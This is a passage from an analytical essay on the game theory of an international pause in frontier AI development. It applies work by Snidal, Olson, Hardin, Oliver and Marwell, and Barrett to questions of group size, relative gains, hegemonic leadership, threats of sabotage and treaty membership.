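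The assumption that states choose independently is harder to defend, because some things, such as whether inspections work, affect every state at once. Suppose inspections have an even chance of working, and each state complies with a probability of 0.99 if they work and 0.81 if they don't. Each state's overall probability of complying is still 0.9, but the probability that all ten comply rises from 0.35 under independence to 0.51. If the states always acted together, that probability would be 0.9 for any number of states.

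States also respond to what they expect from each other, which can make a larger group much less reliable than the simple calculation implies. In the trust game, a state for which pausing alone would be disastrous needed to be at least seven-eighths (0.875) sure that the other would pause. If a breach by any other member would be just as disastrous, and every state thinks each of the others has a 0.9 chance of complying, two states can pause together. In a group of three, each state sees only a 0.81 chance that both of the others will comply, so all three refuse to pause. The simple calculation would have given them a 73% chance of success.

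Mutual dependence can also help a pause last, because states that know a single breach would end it have good reason to watch each other and settle disputes early. The 0.9 figure also depends partly on the agreement's inspections and penalties. The weakest-link calculation is therefore a good reason to worry about a treaty with many doubtful members, but a poor estimate of how likely any particular treaty is to survive.

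### Rivals who compare their gains

Two states would be the best number for a pause if reliability were all that mattered. But two states may also be each other's only serious rivals, and each may then judge an agreement by its relative gains, meaning how much it gains compared with its rival. Realists in international relations, who emphasise that no higher authority protects states, argue that this concern often blocks agreements that would benefit both sides. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that this happens between two states, but argued that the problem shrinks as the number of states grows.

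When there are only two states, any gain by one puts the other behind. When there are more, two states that make a deal both move ahead of everyone outside it, and a state that refuses every deal falls behind those that accept them. In a simplified example, which is not Snidal's own model, each state values a deal at its own gain minus *s* times the average gain of all the other states, where *s* is between 0 and 1. Here *s* is 1, and a deal would give A 10 and B 12. If A and B are the only states, A values the deal at 10 − 12 = −2 and refuses it. If there are three more states, which gain nothing, the average gain of A's four rivals is 12/4 = 3, so A values the deal at 10 − 3 = 7 and accepts. If A refused and B made a deal with C instead, with B gaining 12 and C gaining 10, A's position would worsen by 22/4 = 5.5.

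Snidal also argued that relative gains matter much less if the states are not already in a prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, a state gets 4 if both pause, and 3 if it continues while the other pauses and gets 1. With relative concerns, these payoffs become 4 − 4*s* and 3 − *s*, so the state still prefers a joint pause as long as *s* is below one-third. Above that, the trust game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In a game that is already a prisoner's dilemma, any concern with relative gains makes a pause harder to sustain. In the earlier example with *d* at 0.9, a repeated pause survived if inspectors exposed cheating within six rounds, but if *s* is one half, they must expose it within two.

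A pause differs from the deal between A and B because its main benefit also reaches states outside it. If one state's pause lowers the risk equally for everyone, each rival gains as much from the lower risk as the state itself does, and adding more rivals doesn't reduce their average gain. A fellowship applicant makes a similar objection in a project summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. The applicant argues that Snidal's model has two states cooperating while others stay outside, and that its conclusions fail for public goods among many states. The claim is weak evidence by itself, because the applicant was citing their own master's dissertation, but it is consistent with the arithmetic here.

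Snidal's reasoning applies better to the exclusive part of a pause. Without relative concerns, government A joined a pause if *rL*, the added risk of a catastrophe times its harm, was larger than *W*, the value of the lead. Suppose now that all the other governments have paused, that A's lead would come at their equal expense, and that a catastrophe would harm every state equally. With relative concerns, A joins only if

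*rL*/*W* > (1 + *s*/(*n* − 1)) / (1 − *s*).

If the catastrophe is a thousand times as bad as the lead is good, A will stop only if it believes that continuing adds at least the following risk.

| Weight on rivals' gains (*s*) | 2 states | 5 states | Very many states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.23% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 1.9% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

Rivalry raises the risk that A will tolerate. A larger group lowers it again, as Snidal's argument would suggest, but never by more than half of the increase. The rest remains because the catastrophe would also harm A's rivals, which makes it seem less bad to a government that compares itself with them. If *s* were 1, no risk would make A stop, because a disaster that ruined everyone equally would leave A's relative position unchanged. It is hard to believe that any government thinks quite like this, so an intermediate value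 of *s* is a better guide to a choice about catastrophe.

Even a moderate concern with relative position would make the terms of a pause hard to settle. The Open University's *China and the USA* points out that states concerned only with their relative capabilities would agree only to changes that kept their existing positions. A pause that froze American and Chinese capabilities at their current levels would preserve the American lead, while a common cap would let China catch up to the limit as American companies waited. Each government would therefore prefer a form of pause that the other disliked, even if both feared the same catastrophe.

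### Objections to Snidal's result

Joseph Grieco, a leading defender of the realist view, replied to Snidal's argument in Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). He objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realists' arguments instead of confronting them. He found a related model by Robert Powell constructive, but said it ignored other reasons states might be sensitive to relative gains. Powell responded by discussing the value of different assumptions about what states want and what constrains them. Snidal defended his analysis and added a proof meant to show that his central result didn't depend on the assumptions Grieco had objected to.

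The result in the example with A and B depends heavily on averaging over all the other states, which treats every rival as equally important. A government that worried about only one rival would give that state all the weight in the average, and would behave as though there were two states even in a world of 193. The United States and China come close to this, as Bessent's warning about Chinese models suggests. Snidal allowed that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states matter most, and an AI pause would be such a case.

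A later challenge came from Mosher (2003), who argued in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* that states compare percentage gains, and that new states now appear when existing ones break up. He found that, under these assumptions, relative-gains concerns can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions as the number of states grows. For example, if A and B each have 100 units of wealth, a deal that gives each of them 10 leaves their ratio unchanged. If B then splits into two states of 50, and A makes the same deal with one of them, A grows by 10% and its partner by 20%, which gives A a reason to hesitate that it didn't have before the split.

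Mosher's point about percentages suits AI fairly well, since the gap between two countries' compute is usually easier to grasp as a ratio. His point about break-up does not suit AI well, because a new AI power would more probably be an existing state that had bought or built enough chips than a state formed by a break-up. Its arrival would give the United States and China a common reason to worry about being overtaken.

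That might push the two countries together, but a third power can also make an agreement harder to reach. In standard models of bargaining before a war, two states that know each other's strength and can keep their promises always have some deal that both prefer to fighting. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, showed that war can be an equilibrium once three states are bargaining, even without hidden information or broken promises. Three-sided bargaining can fail, for example, if three states are dividing 12 units and any two could attack the third and take everything, losing 3 units between them in the fighting. The attackers would end up with 9 units, so peace requires every pair to hold at least 9 already. Each state belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs' holdings add up to 24, but peace would require 27. Under any division, at least one pair would do better by fighting.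 Three AI powers negotiating a pause could face a milder version of this problem if two of them could always gain more by sharing their chips and research against the third.

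## Can one dominant state bring about a pause by itself?

None of this bargaining would be necessary if one state gained enough from a pause to bring it about alone. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". The obvious candidate is the United States, which hosts about three-quarters of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset. A year after his book appeared, Olson applied the idea to NATO, which was almost as lopsided. The United States earned about 60% of the alliance's combined income in 1964.

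### Who paid for NATO

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) asked why the United States spent a larger share of its income on defence than its European allies did, even though the Europeans were nearer to the Soviet Union and less able to defend themselves. They assumed that each ally follows its own interests, whereas some people at the time attributed the difference to American moral superiority. Forces that deter an attack on one member also protect the others, so each ally treats the others' forces as free defence and buys less of its own.

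They illustrated this with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which is half the size. The numbers here are not theirs. Suppose defence costs 6 a unit and, when the two countries have *Q* units between them, more defence is worth 16 − 2*Q* a unit to Big Atlantis and 8 − *Q* to Little Atlantis. Each country buys defence until more of it is worth less than it costs. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy 5 units and Little Atlantis 2. As an ally, Little Atlantis already benefits from Big Atlantis's 5 units, and more defence is then worth only 3 a unit to it, so it buys none and Big Atlantis pays the whole bill of 30. The two would do best with 6 units, but Big Atlantis has no reason to buy the sixth on its own.

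The result is less extreme if free defence makes Little Atlantis feel richer, because it then spends some of the savings on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser showed that the larger country still pays a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefits. They made an exception for all-out war, in which a country might not reduce its effort at all when its allies do more. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while American forces grew.

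To test the model, they ranked fourteen NATO members by national income and by the share of it they spent on defence in 1964. The United States came first on both lists, spending 9.0%, and Luxembourg came last on both, spending 1.7%. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.49, narrowly significant at the 5% level. For 1960 it was 0.635.

With only fourteen countries, a single one can greatly change the result. Recalculated from the 1964 figures, the correlation falls to 0.36 and is no longer significant without either the United States or Luxembourg. Without Portugal it rises to 0.73. Portugal was one of the smallest members but spent 7.7% of its income on defence while fighting an independence movement in Angola. Olson and Zeckhauser used Portugal to argue that countries contribute more to a common good when they also get something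 for themselves, so an alliance whose members distrust each other may have larger forces than a harmonious one.

Their best evidence comes from NATO's shared pipelines and depots, for which each member paid a fixed percentage of any new cost. By their figures for 1960, the United States had about 63% of the members' combined income and paid 74% of their military budgets, but only 37% of the bill for this infrastructure. The smaller members paid more than their share of income, as the model predicts under this rule. The European members also had another reason to pay, since the facilities were in Europe and eventually belonged to the host countries. Governments could also pay for the inspectors of an AI pause by fixed percentages, but the cost of stopping training would still fall on whoever was doing it.

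Later research gave the theory mixed support. Todd Sandler and John Forbes found in 1980 that the link between size and defence burden had weakened after the 1960s. They attributed this to NATO's shift from relying on American nuclear retaliation, which protected everyone, to conventional forces, which mostly protect the country where they are stationed. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer (2015) measured free riding by how little an ally responded to changes in American and Soviet spending. They concluded that the other allies did free ride on the United States, but that the smallest did so no more than the rest. By NATO's estimates for 2024, Poland spent 4.1% of its income on defence, and Estonia spent 3.4%, about the same share as the United States. Both countries border Russia. A state's fear of the danger can therefore matter as much as its size, so the state with the most compute need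 not be the one most willing to bear the burden of an AI pause.

### Leaders that provide and leaders that coerce

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger gave dominant states a still larger role. In *The World in Depression* (1973) he argued that the slump of the 1930s lasted so long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. He thought a stable world economy needed "one stabilizer", a country willing to keep its markets open in a recession and lend in a crisis. His argument became the basis of hegemonic stability theory, which holds that an open world economy is most likely when a single state, the hegemon, is much more powerful than the rest.

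*Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner, 1989) describes two versions of the theory. Kindleberger's treats stability as a collective good that small countries have no reason to supply. The other, associated with Robert Gilpin and Krasner, is about security and relative gains. In this version, a hegemon can safely promote openness because it is too far ahead to worry about what its rivals gain. If the same holds for AI, a government with a very large lead would find a pause easier to accept than one whose rival was close behind.

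The theory's advocates predicted that the world economy would become less open as American power declined. Webb and Krasner found that the American share of output in the OECD, a group of rich market economies, fell from 58% in 1953 to 39% in 1975 and then stayed at about that level. International trade nevertheless kept growing faster than output.

Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, accepted that American power had helped create the trade and monetary agreements of the 1940s, but argued that such arrangements are easier to maintain than to create. Once they exist, governments can keep them going without a hegemon if they share enough interests. On this view, a dominant United States might be needed only to start a pause. But a state with the power to lead may be unwilling to do so. Keohane (2016), in *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, recalled that in 1984 he had expected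 American "egoism" to make the country less willing to invest in leadership. Trump's opposition to any global control of AI is a clearer example of that unwillingness than anything in the trade policy of the 1980s.

In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) objected that the theory failed to distinguish between two kinds of leader. According to the summary in *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, a benevolent hegemon provides public goods for all the other states, while a coercive one makes them contribute, possibly on terms that mainly suit itself. Snidal also questioned the assumption that the remaining states could not act together. He used simple models to show that a hegemon's decline can leave the group better off and the benefits more fairly divided.

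The Atlantis example shows how this could happen, though it is not Snidal's model. Suppose the two countries become equal in size and each values an additional unit of defence at 12 − 1.5*Q*. Without negotiating, they now supply only 4 units instead of 5, because neither wants as much as Big Atlantis did. The best amount for both together is still 6. When Big Atlantis paid for everything, an agreement to supply 6 units would have added only 1.5 to their joint gains. It would now add 6, four times as much, so they have more reason to negotiate. Equal partners may also find it easier to agree on how to split the cost.

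*Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* (Hausken and Plümper, 1996) models when a dominant state would coerce others. In its model of the United States, the European Community and Japan, either one state pays for a public good alone or at least two share the cost. To pay alone, a state needs 47% of the three members' combined size for a fairly cheap good and 67% for a more expensive one. Above a certain cost, no state will pay alone, however large it is. A hegemon that can pay alone lets the others free ride if coercing them would cost more than they would contribute. Otherwise it coerces them. Only China can stop training in China, so a Chinese contribution would be worth a great deal to an American government that wanted a pause. By this reasoning, that government would pressure China rather than let it free ride, unless the pressure would be very costly, as it may well be against a state with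 nuclear weapons.

### Restraint by the leader alone

In NATO, American spending could substitute for European spending, because an American missile deterred an attack on Belgium whether or not Belgium had paid for it. But American restraint can't substitute for Chinese restraint in an AI pause. If only the United States stopped training models, it would remove only the danger from its own systems.

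Even that benefit may be partly lost, because an American pause could raise the danger from other countries' training by some amount δ. Those countries might hire researchers who had lost their projects, or rent the idle chips. The earlier condition for stopping, that the added risk times the harm (*rL*) exceeds the value of the lead (*W*), then becomes (*r* − δ)*L* > *W*. If the catastrophe is again a thousand times as bad as the lead is good, and *r* is 1%, a pause that left other countries' behaviour unchanged would be worth ten times as much as the lead. If δ were 0.95 percentage points, the same pause would be worth only half as much as the lead. The group would be privileged in the first case but not in the second, with the same share of compute in both.

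In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* made this argument about companies. AI systems already wrote most of Anthropic's code, and the company warned that they might eventually design their own successors. It thought having the option to slow down or pause would be good, but that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint one, because "it would change who the front-runner is". It added that everyone might be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In the terms used earlier, it described itself as a player in a trust game.

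The argument may be sincere, but it also suits a company that wants to keep building. An analyst quoted by the technology news site SiliconANGLE saw the essay as strategic marketing to investors, though he shared the worry about rivals and thought computing was much harder to track than nuclear facilities. In a discussion of *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter said that a pause by a leading laboratory would send a strong political signal, but admitted that it was unclear whether it would achieve anything. A signal from the American government would be stronger, but its main audience would be Beijing, which could read it as a sign of fear or as an opportunity.

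Another reply is that a leader far enough ahead can wait without being overtaken. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States should build a large lead over China partly so that it could use some of it for safety. How long the United States could wait depends on how fast China could expand its computing capacity. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the United States hosted about five times as much computing performance as China. If Chinese capacity doubled every year, China would catch up in 2.3 years. If it grew 4.5 times a year, the growth rate of the compute used for top models, China would catch up in just over one year. Correcting the shares for Chinese secrecy reduces these times to about sixteen months and seven months.

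Compute is only part of a lead. Followers also learn from the leader's published research and train on the output of its models, so a pause by the leader might slow them down too. But the leader would have to estimate its lead before pausing, and current and former American officials disagree about how large it is. Bessent's estimate would leave room for a long pause, while McGuire's would leave little. Either way, the lead would shrink during the pause, and a government that had paused alone would probably resume before losing it. Formal models of AI races also study this trade-off between safety and the size of a lead.

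### What happened when Saudi Arabia cut its output

Saudi Arabia once restrained its oil output on behalf of a group whose other members did not restrain theirs. By the early 1980s, high oil prices had reduced demand and drawn in new supplies from the North Sea, Mexico and Alaska. To keep the price up, the oil exporters' organisation OPEC set production quotas for its members in March 1983. Saudi Arabia, the largest member, got no fixed quota. As the swing producer, it was to raise or lower its output by whatever amount kept the price steady.

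Saudi output fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to little more than 2 million in the summer of 1985. Other members sold more than their quotas allowed, and producers outside OPEC kept expanding. At official prices, Saudi Arabia's daily sales fell from over $300 million to about $60 million. Both this free riding and lower world oil consumption contributed to the decline. Saudi Arabia bore nearly all the sacrifice, but OPEC still had to lower the price twice.

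Saudi Arabia gave up in late 1985 and raised its output. The oil price fell from around $30 a barrel to around $10 within months, which hurt producers with high costs most. In December 1986 the members agreed on new quotas. Saudi Arabia has since made other cuts alone, including one of a million barrels a day from July 2023, while American output rose to a record. The largest member can cut alone for a while, and will do so for longer if the others do not expand enough to cancel its cuts.

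Saudi Arabia could punish other producers because its oil was still in the ground and its wells were ready to pump. A state that paused AI training would lose some of its power to punish each month, as its chips aged and its rivals drew closer. Its threat to resume would also be less believable if it had stopped for fear of a catastrophe, since resuming would bring back the danger. Olson and Zeckhauser noticed a similar weakness in NATO. The United States could hardly threaten to disarm unless Europe paid more, because if the Soviet Union took advantage there would be no second chance.

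### Paying others to stop

A dominant state that wants a pause therefore has to change what other states do, and the least hostile way is to pay them. In the earlier group of five states, each state that paused lost 10 and brought 4 to every state, itself included. Suppose one of them is so much more exposed to the danger that each pause is worth 12 to it. It would pause alone, for a net gain of 2. It could also offer 6 to each of the other four to pause, which would exactly cover their net loss. Each deal would bring it 12 for a payment of 6, so it would end up with 26 instead of 2.

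Paying other states to stop works only if the payer knows how much they would lose by stopping. Every state has a reason to exaggerate its loss, and one with no plans for frontier training might start training just to be paid to stop. China would also want far more than a small state, since it would be giving up a chance to lead, and it might ask for something other than money. The United States has bought restraint before. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium reactors in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors of a safer type. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the deal collapsed. By then the promised reactors were years behind schedule, so each side could say the other had not kept its promises.

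Instead of money, the leading state could offer a share in the technology, such as access to its best existing models, to any country that stopped training its own. The leader would give up little, because a model can serve many users. But other governments would have to trust that the access would last. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns that it did not define. A government that had given up its own programme in return for access to those models would have lost that access.

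Access to chips is a stronger inducement, since few countries can make advanced ones, and it could be what Olson calls a selective incentive. But export controls already deny China the best American chips, whether or not it limits training. To reward restraint, Washington would have to lift some of those controls, and the chips it then sold would make it easier for China to break the pause later. Chips with built-in limits might avoid this problem once they are ready for use. The United States would also need the other governments in the chip supply chain to sell and withhold on the same terms. The inducement will weaken as China builds more of its own chips.

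### Threats of sabotage

The most discussed proposal for enforcing restraint without a treaty relies on threats. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that great powers would sabotage any rival's attempt to build an AI system capable of dominating them. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state could begin with spying and covert interference in a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centre.

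Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought this standoff already existed, because data centres are large, visible and easy to damage. They wanted governments to make it more stable by stating which actions they would respond to and building data centres away from cities. They also wanted controls on chips and safeguards against the theft of models, mainly to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states.

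Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) does not depend on a dominant state, because China could sabotage an American project just as the United States could sabotage a Chinese one. "Superintelligence Strategy" warned that an American crash programme to build superintelligence would provoke such sabotage. If this is right, a state with a lead in compute has less power to impose a pause than it seems to, and its weaker rivals have more.

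The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one respect, because a threat of sabotage may need a much higher chance of success to deter a state. Suppose a state gains *W* if its project succeeds and loses *K* if a rival sabotages it. The threat deters the project only if the chance of successful sabotage is above *W*/(*W* + *K*). The loss from a nuclear war might be a hundred times what a state hoped to gain, so a 1% chance would be enough. The loss from a ruined training run might be a tenth of what the lead is worth, so the chance would have to be above 91%. Bombing would raise *K*, but it would also raise the risk of war between nuclear powers, which makes the threat harder to believe.

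Critics have doubted that sabotage could be so reliable. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that states could not tell well enough how close a rival was, or be confident that an attack would stop it for long. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, raised similar doubts that year and worried that such attacks could escalate. A developer can keep copies of a model in several places and spread its training over several sites. Progress also comes in small steps, so there may be no obvious moment to strike. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered that deterrence was still the best option, and that rivals need not agree on an exact red line for it to work.

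Better inspections would answer some of these objections, but the state that fears sabotage would have to let the inspectors in, and it would want a promise in return. A threat to attack a project gives a government a reason to stop only if stopping makes it safe, and China would not be safe if it stopped while American companies kept training models. So the United States could make its threat effective against China only by accepting a similar limit.

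## Does the number of states matter, or the smallest coalition that gains?

A state that would lose by pausing alone may still gain by pausing with a few others. The political scientist Russell Hardin argued in *Collective Action* (1982) that a group's prospects depend on the size of the smallest subgroup whose members would gain by acting together, and that the size of the whole group has no independent effect. If he was right, it would make little difference to a pause whether six or sixty states had frontier compute, as long as a few of them would gain by pausing together.

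### Hardin's *k*

Olson claimed that in a larger group, any few members receive a smaller share of the benefit and so have less reason to act. Hardin examined this claim in his third chapter. He used *k* for the size of a subgroup that "just barely stands to benefit from providing the good" when nobody else helps (quoted in Wikisum's *Hardin*, an anonymous set of student notes). If *k* is 1, the group is privileged in Olson's sense.

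Hardin got the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had used *k* similarly in a 1973 article on choices such as whether ice hockey players wear helmets. Players see a little better without a helmet, so each prefers not to wear one, but most would accept a rule that made everyone wear one. In Schelling's many-person version of the prisoner's dilemma, *k* is the smallest number of people who, by cooperating, are better off than if nobody had cooperated.

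Suppose that each state that pauses gives up 6 and, by lowering the risk of a catastrophe, brings every state, including itself, 2. If *j* states pause, each of them gains 2*j* − 6. Three pausing states break even and four gain 2 each, so *k*, the smallest coalition that gains, is 4. The formula doesn't include *n*, the number of states in the world. Four pausing states would each gain 2 in a group of five or fifty, because the benefit to other states doesn't reduce theirs.

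Hardin concluded that Olson had confused two ways of sorting groups, by the number of members and by whether any member would gain from acting alone. Groups with such a member, called privileged groups, are often small, but the logic of collective action doesn't require them to be.

But a low *k* doesn't guarantee success. A state that leaves a four-state pause saves 6 and loses only the 2 it gained from its own pause, so it comes out 4 ahead if the other three keep pausing. The four states therefore still face a prisoner's dilemma. They have to detect cheating and agree on how to respond, which Olson thought small groups were good at. Under Hardin's argument, much of Olson's reasoning about small numbers still holds, but it applies to the states that have to act instead of to everyone who benefits.

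The size of the whole group can also matter in a way the formula omits. Five identical states can form a coalition of four in five ways, and fifty can form one in 230,300 ways. Every state would rather stay outside the coalition and get 8 without contributing than join it and get 2. In the larger group, each state can more easily hope that some other four will act, even though *k* is the same.

### What inequality does to *k*

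Hardin's fifth chapter deals with groups whose members differ. According to *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988), he proved that the "efficacious subgroup", the part of a group that can provide the good, is smaller when members are more unequal.

For example, suppose there are ten states and each state's pause is worth 20 to all of them combined. If they benefit equally, each gets 2 and *k* is 4. Now suppose two of them fear a catastrophe more than the rest, so each pause is worth 5 to each of those two and 1.25 to each of the other eight. The total is still 20, but the two could pause together and gain 4 each, so *k* is 2. If a single state valued each pause at 7, it would pause alone. Inequality also makes it more obvious who has to act, which makes it easier to choose one coalition out of thousands.

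But inequality in what states give up by pausing can have a different effect. Suppose two large states each have six times as much training to stop as each of the eight small ones. A large state that pauses gives up 18 and brings every state 6, while a small one gives up 3 and brings every state 1. If all ten paused, the total loss and benefit would be the same as in the equal group. Any four small states would gain by pausing together, so *k* is still 4, but a large state would gain only if at least nine of the ten paused.

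In that case the smallest coalition that gains contains neither the United States nor China, the states whose training is most dangerous. They would have by far the most training to stop, so the two could form a coalition that gains only if they also saw much more to gain from a pause than other states do. Field studies of shared forests and irrigation systems have likewise found that inequality can help or hinder cooperation.

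*k* also depends on what governments believe, since no coalition will seem worth joining to a government that thinks the risk negligible.

### When newcomers cost nothing

The forty-six extra states made no difference to *k* because of jointness of supply, the degree to which a good costs the same however many people enjoy it. A bridge, for example, costs the same to build whether a hundred people cross it or a thousand. The sociologists Oliver and Marwell considered jointness of supply the main problem with Olson's claim about size.

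Oliver and Marwell agree that Olson's claim holds when the cost of a good rises in proportion to the number of people who share it. They imagined a university department whose members share all its computer terminals. One more terminal does a tenth as much for its buyer in a department of a hundred as in a department of ten, so she has to value computer access ten times as highly before she will pay for it. But few goods that cannot feasibly be withheld from anyone are used up in this way, and Oliver and Marwell had to invent a rule against private terminals to make their example work. Olson wrote in a footnote that most of the goods he studied had "a large measure of jointness", but Oliver and Marwell point out that he never worked out what this meant for group size.

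When a good is fully joint, a larger group may even do better, because it is more likely to include somebody who wants the good enough to pay for it. One example is a costly connection to BITNET, an early computer network for universities. If one user in a hundred is willing and able to pay, the chance that a site with *n* users has at least one such person is 1 − 0.99^*n*. That is about 10% for ten users, 63% for a hundred and nearly 100% for a thousand. If the good is so expensive that nobody would pay for it, extra members don't help.

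Oliver and Marwell found that a larger group may need fewer contributors. Suppose the users of a computer want software that costs $125 and are willing to give $5 each on average. If everyone would give exactly $5, buying it would take 25 people. If some would give more and others less, fewer than 25 of the most generous can cover the cost. A larger group contains more unusually generous people, so the number needed falls further. Oliver and Marwell called these contributors the critical mass.

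| Number of users | Everyone gives $5 | Symmetric differences | A few give much more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 17 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 16 | 7 |

The middle column is for contributions that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the last column is for a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of large givers. Oliver and Marwell state that both distributions have a standard deviation of $1. But the probabilities they list for the lognormal case imply a standard deviation of more than $2, so the last column reflects greater overall inequality as well as the long tail.

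They also cited studies of protest. One study of the 1960s riots in American cities found that the size of the Black population was the best predictor of disorder, and another found that larger universities had more demonstrations. These findings show that large groups act, but they are weaker evidence that large groups get what they want. A larger population would produce more incidents even if its members were just as reluctant to take part as those of a smaller one.

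The critical-mass argument applies only partly to governments. It treats what each person would give as fixed and leaves out the temptation to let others contribute. It also assumes that a larger group is a larger random sample from the same population, but going from the ten governments with the most compute to all 193 UN members adds no large contributors. Nor can one state's restraint replace another's, the way one person's $20 towards buying software can replace anyone else's.

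The safety from a pause is nearly fully joint, but policing it is less so, because each country with large data centres needs its own inspections. A country without any adds almost nothing to the cost of policing.

### When the states that keep racing do harm

The example has so far left out the exclusive part of a pause, the chance to lead in AI. Suppose now that each state that keeps racing costs every pausing state 1, because it gains ground on them. With *j* states pausing and *n* − *j* racing, each pausing state gains 2*j* − 6 − (*n* − *j*). It comes out ahead if

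3*j* > 6 + *n*.

The formula now includes the number of states, and *k* rises as that number grows. The table compares this version with the original example and with one in which each pause brings a fixed benefit of 10, divided among all the states.

| Number of states | *k* if each pause brings every state 2 | *k* if states divide a benefit of 10 | *k* if each pause brings every state 2 and racing states do harm |
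|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 20 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 50 | 4 | 31 | 19 |

Rivalry therefore makes group size matter again, even though the safety itself is fully joint. The effect is weaker than when states divide the benefit, since *k* falls from 80% of the group with five states to 38% with fifty. More intense rivalry strengthens the effect. If each racing state lowered each pausing state's payoff by 4 instead of 1, all five states would have to pause in a group of five, and eight in a group of ten.

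As in the weakest-link calculation, *n* counts only states that are able to race, so adding a hundred countries without frontier compute would not change *k*. If chips and cheaper training methods spread to new states, *k* would rise, which is a reason to agree on a pause early.

Rivalry also means that a state loses less by joining when more states have already paused. In a group of twenty, the first state to pause loses 23, because it gives up 6, gets 2 back and falls behind nineteen rivals. If the other nineteen have already paused, the last state loses only 4 by joining them. So states that join early need much more reassurance or compensation than those that join late. A treaty that takes effect for all its members on the same day avoids this problem because no state has to go first.

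### Large groups that compete with small ones

Collective action often has opponents. A campaign for a pause would have to overcome a few AI companies that each have a great deal to lose. Olson's reasoning suggests that the companies would win, because each has a larger stake than each supporter of a pause and less reason to leave the work to others. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled such contests and found that the larger group often has the better chance of winning.

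In their model, a group's probability of winning is its share of the competing groups' total effort. Members choose their own effort and are tempted to free ride. The prize can be something they must divide, such as a subsidy, or something each enjoys in full, such as a law they all favour, or a mixture of the two. Whether size helps depends on how much of the prize's value to a member comes from the part they divide, and on how quickly the burden of further effort rises as a member does more.

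Esteban and Ray measured how quickly the cost of an extra unit of effort rises by an elasticity, *α*, the percentage by which that cost rises when effort rises by 1%. The larger group is at least as likely to win if *α* is no smaller than the share of the prize that is divided among members. When *α* is above 1, the larger group is always more likely to win. The table applies their formulas to a group of eight competing with a group of two.

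| Cost of one more unit of effort | Chance that the eight win a prize they must divide | Chance that the eight win a prize each enjoys in full |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (*α* = 0) | 20% | 50% |
| Rises in proportion to effort (*α* = 1) | 50% | 67% |
| Rises with the square of effort (*α* = 2) | 61% | 72% |

Each of the eight still does less than each of the two, but the eight can produce more in total if effort gets harder the more one person does. Esteban and Ray thought it normally does, since people run short of time, and of money if they cannot borrow freely. They added that rulers have long tried to divide their opponents, which would be a strange policy if small groups were more effective.

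A larger group may win more often without its members being better off. If the winning group must divide a prize of 100 among its members and *α* is 1, each group wins half the time. After the cost of effort is subtracted, each member of the group of two can expect about 22, and each member of the group of eight about 6. If every member of the winning group enjoys the prize in full, the larger group wins more often and its members are better off.

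The same reasoning about costs applies to a slowdown. If each further cut to training costs a state more than the last, ten states that each cut 1 unit will bear a lower total cost than two that each cut 5. If each state's cost is half the square of its cut, the totals are 5 and 25. But this helps only if ten states have training to cut. Frontier training is concentrated in two countries, so most others can't take on any of the cuts.

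### Why a treaty may stop at *k*

A coalition of *k* can get a pause started, but Hardin's argument doesn't explain whether more states will then join. Scott Barrett studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Since no world government can make states keep a treaty, he looked for self-enforcing treaties, which no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. He found that such a treaty could have many members only when states would gain little more from full cooperation than from none. When they would gain much more, only a small part of the group would join.

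The example of the pausing states, without rivalry, is simpler than Barrett's model but shows why this can happen. If four of the five states pause and one then leaves, the other three no longer gain by pausing, so they stop pausing too. The state that left gets nothing instead of 2, so it has a reason to stay. If all five pause and one leaves, the other four still carry on, and the state that left gets 8 instead of 4. The treaty therefore settles at four members, and *k* is both the fewest states that can start it and the most that will stay in it.

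Now let the value of a pause vary while its cost stays at 6.

| What each pause brings every state | States in the treaty, out of 5 | Total gain under the treaty | Total gain if all 5 paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 5 | 2 | 38 | 95 |

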